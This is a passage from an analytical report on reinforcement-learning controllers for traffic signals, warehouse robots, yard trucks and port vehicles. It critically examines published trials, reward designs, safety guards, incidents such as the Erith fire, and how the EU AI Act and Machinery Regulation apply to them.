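| Action | A requested phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late, or the signal rules forbid it | Delay the worst of all; forbidden phases among the mildest |
| Transition | Drivers behave as they would in rain, in snow or with heavy loads | Moderate |
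| Reward | The city also values emissions, safety or fairness | Always worse than a policy trained on the city's goals |

Some controllers run a countdown before a new phase starts, which delays the effect of the policies' decisions. The policies decide every 10 seconds, so with a 60-second delay six decisions are waiting to take effect, and the traffic queues will have changed by the time they do. Predicting the traffic at the moment the phase will start removed most of the loss caused by the delay, while training under the same delay without such a prediction removed little.

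For the observation, transition and reward gaps, Al Rafi and colleagues found no correction that worked everywhere, and one that helped on one network could do harm on another. With failed detectors, even the best correction tended to perform worse than none. A city could not know in advance whether a correction would help or harm at its own junction. Some corrections also use up to 100 trial episodes in the "real" environment, which on a street would mean experimenting on commuters.

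The small effect of forbidden phases is encouraging, because it suggests that ordinary signal rules barely reduce a learned policy's performance. But when a policy chose a forbidden phase, the simulator ignored the choice and kept the current green. A policy that kept choosing forbidden phases would hold the other approaches at red, and if only a quiet side road were affected, average travel time, the benchmark's main measure, would barely change. The benchmark leaves out pedestrians and tests each gap separately.

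### Street trials in Greater Manchester and Cambridge

VivaCity developed its controller with Transport for Greater Manchester, the public transport authority, and a simulation company. After the first junction, the controller took over three neighbouring junctions in Salford in September 2020 (Traffic Technology Today, 2020). VivaCity's account in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, describes roadside sensors that recognise nine types of road user. The company used the sensor data to calibrate a detailed traffic simulation, then trained the policy in it by RL. By 2021 a single agent was running five junctions on a main orbital route.

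Staff watched the system at first, then built alerts for faults and poor performance. They adjusted the alerts until they were willing to leave one Manchester junction running unmonitored from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. An A/B test there compared two controllers at the same site, which is a better design than the CIRCLES team's comparison of vehicles near and far from its cars on I-24.

Operators were also to get a dashboard showing the controller's state, its actions and the demand for each phase. VivaCity does not describe how an operator would take control back, or what the junction would do if the sensors failed. The evening handover implies that another form of control was still available.

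In early results, VivaCity reported journey times 30% shorter on key routes. It later gave an average reduction of 23%, which Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government programme, attributes to one Salford junction in 2021. VivaCity did not publish a margin of error for these figures or say how many days they covered. Transport for Greater Manchester wanted to compare the controller with SCOOT, which coordinates groups of junctions, and MOVA, which optimises single ones. But it told CiTTi Magazine, in *Green means go*, that Covid-19 had perhaps limited the opportunities to do so.

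VivaCity says that SCOOT's performance often falls by up to 30% over time because recalibration is expensive. If the trial replaced a poorly calibrated system, recalibration alone might have produced much of the gain.

The Cambridge trial supports the same conclusion. It compared the learned controller with a recently recalibrated version of MOVA, which extends a green light until the estimated reduction in delay falls below a threshold. Journey times for motor traffic were similar under both.

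*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) explains that MOVA estimates this benefit from two detectors in the road. For Cambridge, learning therefore brings no gain in speed over a well-tuned older system.

The trial's planners also intended to measure average waits for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021). Connecting Cambridgeshire later reported significant benefits for walking and cycling, but gave no waiting times. VivaCity says that an outside evaluator compared its algorithm with MOVA, but the findings it lists cover only the accuracy and detail of its sensors. No independent results appear to be public for Manchester, and neither trial has published counts of crashes, red-light running or blocked junctions. The trials show that an RL controller can run real signals for long periods,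 but they provide almost no evidence on the risks that the cabinet does not prevent.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 would cover trials like these in a member state, but it does not cover these British ones. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes the safety components in this entry as ones that directly protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the system to function.

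Software that detects a slow pedestrian and holds the traffic at red fits that description well. A developer could argue that a policy that only divides green time falls outside it, because the controller and conflict monitor perform the safety functions and the junction needs something to choose its phases. A road authority could reply that a policy that gives pedestrians too little green time endangers them, because some will cross on red. The wording supports both arguments, so a cautious developer would prepare for the high-risk rules.

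Under those rules, the developer has to manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design and data, build in automatic logging, and show that it is accurate and robust. People must be able to oversee the system and to override or stop it. VivaCity's public account leaves out this part. For road traffic, the developer can carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so a developer who expects to retrain the policy should describe the planned changes in the first one. The road authority has to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

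Both must also act on serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An ordinary traffic jam would not qualify, so a controller could repeatedly block a junction without triggering an incident report.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Automated vehicles have separate approval rules.

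## Robot fleets in warehouses

The operator of an automated warehouse controls every vehicle on the floor, whereas a road authority controls the signals but not the drivers. Outside traffic can enter a port or a lorry yard but not the warehouse floor. Ordinary software can therefore prevent most collisions between robots. Jams are harder to prevent, and most research on learned control of warehouse robots is about them.

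In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. On storage floors its robots lift whole shelving units and carry them to workstations, and on sorting floors they carry single packages to chutes.

### How a jam forms and spreads

The software treats the floor as a grid of cells. A task-assignment program decides which robot fetches which shelf, and a path planner finds a sequence of cells for each robot. Before moving, a robot reserves the cells it is about to enter, and it waits if another robot already holds one of them.

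Reserving cells prevents collisions but can produce a deadlock. Suppose an aisle is one robot wide and six cells long, and each robot reserves one cell ahead. Robot A enters at cell 1 and robot B at cell 6. When A reaches cell 3 and B reaches cell 4, each requests the other's cell, and both wait indefinitely even though they have followed every rule. The software could reserve the whole aisle for one robot at a time, but that would also keep out robots going the same way. A deadlock could still occur if the next robot waits in the cell through which the robot in the aisle has to leave.

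One blocked cell can also stop robots whose routes don't include it. Suppose a robot breaks down in an aisle, with ten empty cells between it and the last junction, and another robot bound for that aisle arrives every four seconds. After 40 seconds the ten cells are full, and the next robot stops in the junction. Robots on the cross-aisle then queue behind it, so the jam grows faster because traffic joins from more directions. If queues fill all four sides of a block of shelves, and the robot at the head of each queue needs to turn into the next side, the jam will last even after someone removes the broken robot.

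### Learned task assignment with human pickers

In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022), Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, a team from the University of Edinburgh and the warehouse equipment maker Dematic, used RL to assign tasks. In one of their two simulators, vehicles carry the orders and human pickers walk to meet them and load the items. In the other, robots do the loading.

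A manager policy sends each worker, whether a person or a vehicle, to a zone of the warehouse. The worker's policy then chooses a location within the zone, and the conventional search algorithm A\* finds the shortest path there. The manager and worker policies were trained together by multi-agent RL for 10,000 simulated episodes. Action masking rules out some choices, such as shelves that hold nothing in a vehicle's current order.

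In simulations with four to eight people and eight to 16 vehicles, the best learned version picked 11% to 19% more order lines per hour than the better of two rule-based methods that Dematic uses. In simulations where robots did the loading, the gain over a rule that sends the nearest vehicle was 27% to 28%.

In one version, all workers of the same type shared a single network. In the simulator with loading robots, this version had the lowest pick rate of the learned methods, and Krnjaic and colleagues explain that identical policies can lead to frequent collisions or deadlocks. It still beat the nearest-vehicle rule by 15% in the small layout and 7% in the large one, so an operator who compared only pick rates could have replaced a working rule with a policy that deadlocks. Adding the manager, which spreads the workers across zones, avoided the deadlocks.

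A fleet can also have a high pick rate while some orders wait indefinitely. In the simulator with loading robots, a vehicle earns one point per delivery, and each delivery adds a new request to a list of 20 or 60. The reward does not depend on how long a request has waited, so a shelf in a far corner could stay on the list for the whole episode without directly lowering the reward. The simulator with human pickers gives some protection, because an episode ends only when all 80 orders are complete and every time step subtracts 0.01 from the reward. A real warehouse keeps receiving orders, so its operator would need a separate rule, such as moving any order older than an hour to the top of the list, much as a limit on skipped traffic-signal phases protects a side road.

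The simulated people go wherever the policy sends them, but real pickers take breaks and may disagree with an instruction. The reward counts only the pickers' speed, and Krnjaic and colleagues leave travel distance, which affects employee welfare, for future work. Their results also don't show whether the vehicles would avoid hitting people.

### Amazon's models of robot traffic

Amazon's DeepFleet is probably the best-known learned system in this field, but its published models did not use RL. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks that learned to predict the recorded movements of robots in Amazon warehouses. The most accurate one predicts a robot's next action from the robot's recent history and surroundings. It learned by imitation from about 5 million robot-hours of data. The paper mentions RL only as one way to adapt such models to later uses,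 which might include forecasting congestion and choosing routes.

The team tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of traffic, and the team compared the result with what the robots had done. One measure is the share of travel time that robots lose to other robots:

delay = (actual time − time on an empty floor) / actual time

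A trip that takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor has a delay of 20%. The best model's error was 3.4% of the true delay, so here it would predict between 19.3% and 20.7%. The worst model, which treated the floor as an image with one pixel per cell, had an error of 187%.

This open-loop result shows that a model can reproduce the traffic that Amazon's existing software produces, including its jams, but not that the model can improve on that software. A 60-second forecast also ends before many jams would have finished spreading. Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, but the paper, published two months later, reports no test in a working warehouse and describes applications as still in development. Amazon may have used RL since then without publishing the work.

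The system also needs a separate, fixed program to prevent collisions. When two predicted moves conflict, this program lets one robot reserve the cells and makes the other wait.

### Learned priorities for a conventional planner

*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to decide which robots get priority. The team came from MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company that helped fund the work. They built on prioritised planning, a method from the 1980s that plans for one robot at a time. The robot with the highest priority gets its shortest path. Each later robot gets the best path that never puts it in the same place at the same time as an earlier one.

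The order in which the planner handles the robots can determine whether they move at all. Suppose robot A has to leave a dead-end aisle, and robot B is at the entrance and has to go in. If the planner handles B first, B's path leads into the aisle and A has no way out. If it handles A first, B has to back away, let A pass and then enter. With 100 robots there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, so the planner can try only a few.

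Every five time steps, the policy reads each robot's shortest path to its goals and proposes five orders in which to plan the robots' paths. For each order, the planner works out the paths 20 steps ahead and scores the resulting plan, with a heavy penalty for every robot that has no feasible path. The robots then carry out the first five steps of the best plan.

The policy learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, which the CIRCLES team also used for its cars. At each planning step it loses points for the average distance the robots still have to travel, for each robot that will stand still for the next five steps, and for each robot that the planner could not route. A version trained on the immediate reward alone learned faster but ended with lower throughput. That fits how jams build up, since a bad order may cause trouble only several plans later.

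The tests ran for 800 simulated time steps on two layouts, one based on an Amazon warehouse and a more crowded one shaped like a Symbotic warehouse. The table gives the number of tasks the whole fleet completed, calculated from the published averages per robot. WPPL is a planner that won a 2023 competition for robot coordination, and RH-PBS searches for priorities instead of learning them. Every method had one second to compute each plan.

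| Layout and fleet | Random priorities | WPPL | RH-PBS | Learned priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style, 80 robots | 2,468 | 2,376 | 1,770 | 2,544 |
| Amazon-style, 100 robots | 2,592 | 2,660 | 492 | 2,884 |
| Amazon-style, 120 robots | 2,609 | 2,831 | 404 | 3,067 |
| Symbotic-style, 80 robots | 1,321 | 1,303 | 1,666 | 1,470 |
| Symbotic-style, 100 robots | 1,139 | 1,373 | 1,404 | 1,538 |
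| Symbotic-style, 120 robots | 985 | 1,206 | 211 | 1,357 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 25%, but only over the same planner using random priorities. Robohub, in a reprint of MIT's own article, describes it as a gain "over other methods". The average also seems to include tests in which the planner tried one order at a time. With five orders, as in the table, the learned priorities beat random ones by 19% on average. The gain over WPPL is 7% to 13%, and RH-PBS did better than the learned method with 80 robots on the Symbotic-style layout.

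An operator can also choose the size of the fleet, so the most useful comparison is between methods that each use their best fleet size and planning window. In that comparison, the learned method completed 6% more tasks than its nearest rival on the Amazon-style layout and 4% more on the Symbotic-style one. The 4% gain is no larger than the variation between test runs. Zheng told MIT News that even 2% or 3% can matter greatly in giant warehouses. That is plausible, but a simulator's errors could easily be that large.

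The table also shows that congestion can set in sharply. On the Symbotic-style layout, every method's output fell when the fleet grew from 100 to 120 robots. RH-PBS, the best method with 80 robots, completed about an eighth as many tasks with 120, because it could no longer find a full plan within a second. A warehouse that added robots before a busy season could cross such a threshold without any change to its software.

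In another test, Zheng and colleagues let random priorities build up a jam for 30 planning steps, then switched to the learned priorities. About 15 planning steps later, the number of completed tasks began to rise. The policy had given low priority to robots at the edge of the jam, so the planner moved them away from their goals, which let the robots deeper inside get out. The policy had not been trained specifically to clear jams caused by another method. But this was a single simulated run with no robot failures.

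### What the planner guarantees

In the MIT and Symbotic system, the policy never moves a robot. If the best order leaves some robots without a path, a repair step acts as a runtime guard. It goes through the robots in random order and inserts waits until no two robots will collide within the next 20 steps.

Such a guard suits a warehouse better than a road because it can check exactly whether two robots claim the same cell, while a car's guard has to estimate what another driver will do. The warehouse guard also simplifies the safety case. If the operator retrains the policy, only the argument about congestion needs new evidence, because the argument about collisions rests on the planner and the repair step. Performance is another reason to keep a planner, since Zheng and colleagues note that purely learned methods have not consistently beaten conventional ones in warehouses that run continuously.

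The guard is needed often. With 120 robots on the Symbotic-style layout, the best of the five learned orders left at least one robot without a path in 97% of planning steps, compared with 99% for random orders. With 80 robots, the figures were 34% and 83%. The robots' movements in the most crowded case therefore depended partly on a repair step that processes them in random order.

Zheng and colleagues state that the repair step does not guarantee progress. If four robots stand in a square and each wants the next one's cell, they could all move at once without colliding. But a program that checks them one at a time makes them all wait, because every target cell is occupied. Robots can also keep moving without making progress. Zheng and colleagues report that such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests with random priorities, but they give no count.

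The policy must therefore prevent these jams, but the reward only partly covers that task. A robot loses points for standing still for five steps, but one that shuffles back and forth between two cells avoids that penalty and receives only the much smaller one for distance. The reward does not depend on how long an order has waited. Results averaged over the fleet would barely show that one robot, possibly carrying a customer's groceries, always comes last.

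A robot that stops working is a harder case, and none of these studies tested it. Changing priorities cannot clear a one-lane aisle blocked by a broken robot. The software has to detect the failure, treat the robot's cell as an obstacle, move out the robots behind it and reassign their orders, and someone has to fetch the machine. A simple test would freeze one robot at a random moment, count how many others are stuck five minutes later, and measure how long the fleet takes to return to its normal throughput.

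The collision guarantee also depends on timing, because the simulations, like most work in this field, assume that all robots move in step. If a wheel slips and a robot leaves its cell two time steps late, another robot may arrive on schedule and hit it. Zheng and colleagues leave random delays for future work, so a real warehouse needs a further check that releases a cell only when its robot has left, and sensors or brakes that work if the check fails.

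### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots run on top of a grid. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), a collision between three of the robots caused the fire.

London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) describes a fire reported at 12:42 and brought under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours later. The Brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters. Around 800 staff had left the building before crews arrived, and nobody reported an injury. The fire was deep-seated, and crews stayed on site into Saturday to damp down hot spots.

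There is no public evidence that RL played any part in the collision. Ocado did not mention the control software in its statement or explain why three robots were in the same place. The fire brigade was still investigating the cause when it published its account. A software error, a mechanical failure or a lost radio link could each cause such a collision, and only the first could involve a learned controller.

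The incident shows that a low-speed robot collision can shut down a whole warehouse. Ocado put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, but the entire site stopped filling orders. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* gives the site's capacity as up to 150,000 orders a week, so each day of closure could affect about 21,000 orders. Ocado cancelled some of them (Bateman 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*), and other warehouses filled some of the rest. Vans were delivering from the site again by 18 July, but the grid did not start sending out orders again until the following week.

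In the Erith fire, the sprinklers worked and the staff got out. Ocado credits the limited damage to fire-protection measures, many of which it introduced after a 2019 safety review. That year, an electrical fault had led to the total loss of its warehouse in Andover.

A safety case for a robot fleet therefore has to cover what happens after a collision as well as how the software prevents one. The planner's guarantee does not cover the sprinklers, the evacuation plan or the spare capacity at other sites. The allowed collision rate also has to be very low. A fleet that makes a million trips a week and averages one collision per million trips would have about 50 collisions a year, any of which might start a fire.

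## Yard trucks, port vehicles and the rules for cargo machinery

Goods leaving a warehouse pass through yards and ports, where automated vehicles share the ground with lorry drivers, dock staff and other companies' machines. In a distribution yard, small tractors called yard trucks move trailers between loading docks and parking spots. In a roll-on/roll-off port, similar tractors, called tugs or tug masters, pull trailers up a ramp and park them on a ship's decks. In a container terminal, straddle carriers, tall machines that drive over a container and lift it between their legs, carry containers between the quay cranes and the stacks. Most of this happens on private land, outside the approval rules for road vehicles, so what counts as safe enough depends largely on the site operator and machinery law.

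The vehicles are slow but difficult to drive. Suppose a trailer's axles are 10 metres behind its coupling, and the trailer is at a 1° angle to the tractor. If the tractor reverses in a straight line, the angle grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 10 metres, to 7° after 20 metres and 20° after 30. The driver or controller has to keep correcting the angle all the way to the dock.

### Outrider's claims about its yard trucks

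Outrider, a company in Brighton, Colorado, announced in January 2025 that it had put RL models for path planning into service at customers' yards. According to the company's account in The Robot Report's *Outrider uses reinforcement learning to speed path planning by tenfold* (2025), engineers used years of recorded behaviour to build a curriculum of increasingly difficult training tasks. Training encourages the model to follow traffic rules and keep a safe distance from other vehicles. Outrider then tests the model in simulation and on trucks at its own test site before customers receive it. The company does not say which algorithm it uses, or whether the model produces the final path or only proposes one to a conventional planner.

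The tenfold gain is in planning speed, but Outrider does not give the times in seconds. If planning used to take one second and now takes a tenth of a second, a truck moving at 5 metres per second would travel half a metre before it had a new plan, instead of 5 metres. That would help when a pedestrian steps out. But the figure measures computing time, so it does not show that the paths are safer. Trailers will not move ten times faster either, because part of each job is hitching the trailer and connecting its brake line.

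Outrider says that "redundant safety mechanisms" and traditional functional safety complement the learned models. Functional safety means making sure that a protective function, such as braking for a person, still works when parts fail. The company does not describe the mechanisms, so an outsider cannot tell which sensors they use or whether the mechanisms can stop the truck without the planner.

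Outrider also says that several third-party experts and Fortune 500 customers have validated its safety case. Customers have a reason to check, since their staff walk through the yards. But in its account, the company doesn't name the experts or give counts of collisions, near misses or blocked docks. It also says that it has addressed more than 200,000 safety scenarios. If a truck had passed 200,000 scenarios drawn at random from real yard work, the formula for failure-free trials would support a failure rate below about one in 67,000. But "addressed" may not mean passed, and engineers can only write scenarios they have thought of.

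### Simulated tugs on a roll-on/roll-off ship

*Rolling Cargo Management Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Oucheikh, Löfström and colleagues, 2021) gives its reward function and test results in much more detail. Two of the four researchers worked at the ferry company Stena Line. The team used Unity, a game engine with simulated physics, to train two tugs to collect trailers from a quay and park them on a ship. The tugs share one policy, trained with Proximal Policy Optimization. Each tug observes the distance to nearby objects along nine rays and the attributes of the cargo it detects. It can move, turn, pull a trailer, release it and choose where to put it.

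A tug earns 1 point for placing a trailer correctly and loses 1 for hitting a wall or parked cargo. It also loses 1/7,000 of a point at each time step, in episodes of at most 7,000 steps, and earns 0.01 points for every step that it stays in its lane. As printed, these rewards could be hacked. A tug that parked in a lane for a whole episode would collect about 69 points, while the trained tugs averaged 13.9 on the full task. Oucheikh and colleagues scale the lane reward down by an unstated factor when there are obstacles in the lanes, and their tugs did finish the job, in about 450 steps. But a longer search during training might have led a tug to park in a lane, which would block the ramp.

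The paper is inconsistent about what happens when a tug hits a person. Oucheikh and colleagues list a collision with a moving obstacle among the events that end an episode. They later write that the tug instead loses some reward and carries on, an option they chose because moving obstacles are usually people. Ending the episode would prevent the tug from earning any reward for the trailers it has yet to deliver, whereas a tug that carries on loses only the penalty, whose size the paper does not give. If the penalty is the same as for hitting a wall, a policy that hits one pedestrian and delivers two more trailers scores higher than a cautious one.

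The trained tugs avoided static obstacles every time and pedestrians about 91% of the time. If the 91% applies to each encounter, a tug that meets ten pedestrians has a 39% chance of avoiding them all. Oucheikh and colleagues call the work an initial feasibility study and aim to achieve perfect avoidance with a better reward function. But as the following-gap example showed, a penalty in the reward cannot guarantee perfect avoidance. The tugs would need a separate guard, which the study does not include.

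Even a perfect score would not have been evidence of safety. The researchers trained and tested the tugs in the same scene, so they did not check whether the policy could handle a different ship. The simulation also omits the hardest parts of the real job, which are reversing to attach a trailer and braking and turning with a heavy one. The study does not report how often the two tugs blocked each other, although Krnjaic and colleagues found that warehouse robots with identical policies can deadlock.

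The study also tested a curriculum, the approach that Outrider describes. Training in stages took 6.1 million steps in total and reached an average reward of 13.0, while training on the full task from scratch took 5.7 million steps and reached 13.9. The curriculum would save time only for a team that already had a policy for the easier stage. Outrider's curriculum may work better, but this small test is a reason not to assume a benefit.

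### The straddle carriers at Auckland

Ports of Auckland, in New Zealand, began automating its Fergusson Container Terminal in 2016. It planned to finish in late 2019 or early 2020, according to Daily Cargo News. Driverless straddle carriers were to load and unload lorries and run most of the container yard. The project still had no end date when the board cancelled it in June 2022, according to 1News' *$65m down the drain as Auckland Port ditches automation project* (2022).

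The port used automation software and a guidance system from a supplier, not RL, and no published account mentions a learned controller. A learned controller would still have to go through the same stage, in which engineers prove that the vehicles work while the terminal keeps serving ships.

Two collisions are on public record. In November 2020 an automated carrier went out of control and ran into a stack, and in June 2021 another hit a container because of a software fault. The details come from Freight News' *Voice of the workers scuppers port’s automation plans*, which largely reports a union leader's views. RNZ's *Auckland port's automation scheme scrapped, Mayor responds* (2022) confirms that the port had paused the project over safety after a carrier went out of control.

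The board gave other reasons for stopping. It cited continuing delays, according to interest.co.nz, and performance below expectations, according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project* (2022). Container News reported that the board had no confidence in the projected timeline or cost. According to two independent assessments the board had commissioned, the project needed significant further investment. Chief executive Roger Gray told 1News, "we just couldn't make it work".

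The new wharf and cranes stayed in use, and Newstalk ZB reported that the port would convert the carriers to manual driving. The write-off of about NZ$65 million was mainly for the software and guidance system. Port Technology's *Ports of Auckland posts loss following scrapped automation works* gives the final figure as NZ$63.1 million, which left the port with a loss of NZ$10.3 million after a profit of NZ$45.6 million the previous year.

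A rough calculation shows why validation on a live site can take so long. Suppose the port wanted 95% confidence that its carriers collided less than once in 100,000 container moves. It would need about 300,000 consecutive collision-free moves, which would take about 300 days at 1,000 automated moves a day. Each collision, and each software change made in response, would restart the count. The two known collisions were about seven months apart, so on these assumptions the port could not have completed the count between them. Open-loop testing, which the I-24 speed-limit policy went through before its launch, would have helped only in part. The software can propose routes while people drive, but this does not test whether a carrier follows its route.

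### Braking that does not depend on the planner

Container terminals usually keep people out of the area where automated carriers run. In factories and warehouses where people and driverless trucks share the floor, manufacturers rely on ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. It requires the truck to detect people in its path and brake for them, and the manufacturer to demonstrate that the system doing this is reliable.

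The usual detector is a safety laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane a little above the floor. Engineers define a protective field in front of the truck that is at least as long as its stopping distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the braking rate. At 2 metres per second, with t = 0.3 seconds and a = 1 m/s², the truck needs 2.6 metres. At 1 metre per second it needs only 0.8. A safety controller therefore measures the speed itself and selects the matching field. If anything enters that field, the controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes without consulting the navigation software.

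The standard requires performance level d, the second-highest of five grades, for detecting people. At that level, a dangerous fault occurs on average less than once in a million hours of operation. A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year would average less than one such fault every two years, and the fault would cause an injury only if someone was in the way before it was discovered.

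The planner can stay uncertified because the truck stops before it reaches a person, whatever path the planner chooses. A developer can therefore replace a hand-written planner with an RL policy without repeating the argument that the truck won't hit people. The repair step in the MIT and Symbotic warehouse system also keeps that argument separate from the planner, but the scanner is a stronger guard because it detects what is physically in front of the truck.

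The argument fails if the planner can influence the guard. A truck that picks up a pallet has to drive towards an object inside its protective field, so engineers shrink or switch off part of the field at pick-up points. If the safety controller relies on the navigation software to identify those points, a position error could switch off the protection in a busy aisle, so the position signal needs the same level of assurance as the scanner.

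Yard trucks do not fit the scheme as easily. At 6.7 metres per second (15 mph), with half a second's delay and braking at 2.5 m/s², a loaded truck needs about 12 metres to stop. Certified laser scanners typically have protective fields shorter than 10 metres, and rain or fog can cause false stops. A scanner on the tractor also cannot detect a person behind the trailer when the truck reverses towards a dock. Outrider's safety mechanisms would have to solve these problems, so a description of those mechanisms would be more informative than the tenfold planning figure.

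### Falling loads, other trucks and blocked lanes

A truck that detects a person and brakes can still drop its load. A stack of boxes 2 metres high on a base 0.8 metres deep starts to tip when the truck brakes at more than 0.4 g, or about 3.9 m/s². Boxes with little grip slide forward at perhaps 2 m/s². Harder braking allows a shorter protective field but makes the load more likely to fall on the person the truck stopped for.

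Cornering puts the same forces on the load. A truck that takes a bend of 1-metre radius at 2 metres per second accelerates sideways at 4 m/s², enough to topple that stack, and the scanner does not react because nobody is in the way. If a learned planner chooses both the speed and the curve, a separate rule has to limit cornering speed according to the load. The standard treats load handling separately from the detection of people, so the safety case needs a separate argument for load handling.

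The field also does not reliably prevent collisions between two moving trucks. Two trucks approaching head-on at 2 metres per second each, with the 2.6-metre field from the example above, together need 5.2 metres to stop, but neither brakes until they are 2.6 metres apart. After the 0.3-second delay they are 1.4 metres apart, and they collide while each is still moving at about 1.6 metres per second. The scanner may also miss raised forks or an overhanging load, because its beam stays close to the floor. Fleet software usually prevents such meetings by reserving stretches of the route, so the safety argument has to cover the software too. A manufacturer could instead size the fields for two moving trucks, but this would cause more unnecessary stops.

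Protective stops can cause congestion. If 20 trucks an hour use a single-lane corridor and each stops there for 30 seconds because somebody is walking past, the corridor is blocked for 10 minutes in every hour. A policy trained in a simulator without protective stops is not trained to avoid that corridor. On a ship's ramp, one tug that stops for a stray strap or a passing crew member holds up every trailer behind it and may delay the sailing. A truck that stands still generally satisfies the protective scheme, so the operator has to set its own limit on how long a truck may block a lane and decide who clears the lane.

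### The EU Machinery Regulation

The rules for selling such vehicles in the European Union will change on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), the old directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement and does not account for driverless machines. The reform also responds to doubts about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before they sell a product.

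The regulation covers trucks, tugs and straddle carriers, but not vehicles approved for public roads or machinery installed on seagoing ships. A tug that only drives aboard to drop off a trailer is not installed on the ship, so the regulation presumably covers it.

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The exceptions are in Annex I, which does not list driverless trucks as such. For the six categories in Part A of the annex, an outside assessor called a notified body must be involved, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. Two of these categories concern learned systems: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to carry out a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. When a learned system is built into a machine, the notified body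 assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. How an RL policy is treated therefore depends on what the manufacturer relies on it to do.

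| Design | Assessment under the regulation |
|---|---|
| RL planner, with a conventional scanner and brakes as the protection | The planner is not in Annex I. The scanner is in Part B, so its maker can assess it alone if it fully applies recognised European standards |
| Learned person detector that keeps learning in use | Part A: a notified body has to assess it |
| Learned person detector, or driving policy relied on to avoid people, frozen before delivery | Disputed |

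A manufacturer can thus avoid outside assessment of an RL planner by claiming no safety benefit from it. This is sound if the scanner and brakes provide all the protection, but not if the risk assessment relies on an unstated assumption that the planner keeps its distance from other vehicles, as Outrider trains its model to do.

The regulation covers some of the gaps in the scanner scheme. If a manufacturer arranges several machines to work as a single whole, the risk assessment must include the risks from their interaction, which would cover two trucks under common control meeting head-on. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and keep each record for a year. These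 rules don't limit how long a machine may block a lane, because the law protects people, animals, property and the environment, which a queue doesn't ordinarily harm.

Retraining usually leaves the original assessment in place. A change counts as a substantial modification only if it was not planned by the manufacturer, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires new protective measures. A retrained planner would rarely meet all three conditions if the scanner is unchanged. A log must also record new versions of safety software for five years.

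### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Nearly all learned controllers in this field, including the one on I-24, have fixed weights while they operate. If the term covers only machines that keep learning in use, hardly any of these controllers would need assessment by a notified body.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading. It says the regulation covers systems with adaptive capability regardless of when the learning happens, so a model trained once and then fixed still counts, and it explicitly includes RL models frozen after training. It reasons that a neural network's unpredictability comes from training and remains after the weights stop changing. Intertek sells assessments of this kind and so stands to gain from the wide reading, but its point about unpredictability is correct.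 The delivery vehicle in the AMLAS-RL example had a frozen policy and still failed when it started near an obstacle.

The regulation's criteria also give Intertek some support. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, no recognised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions can apply to a frozen network.

The text alone seems to favour the narrow reading of "self-evolving", which excludes frozen policies. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and to prevent dangerous changes to settings that the machine makes during its "learning phase". A frozen policy does not evolve after delivery and changes none of its settings. Intertek's reading also makes "self-evolving" nearly redundant, since it would cover every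 system that uses machine learning. But a manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading risks having to withdraw a product if a court or a national authority disagrees.

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. Its expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on control systems and protection against tampering. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by a machine-safety software company, reports that ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply, the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions or finished the text on autonomous mobile machines.

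### How the 2026 amendment changed the overlap with the AI Act

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a truck had to comply with two laws. The AI Act listed machinery among the products whose high-risk AI systems had to meet the Act's requirements directly, as well as those of the product's own law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a different list, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply, chiefly the one that defines high-risk systems.

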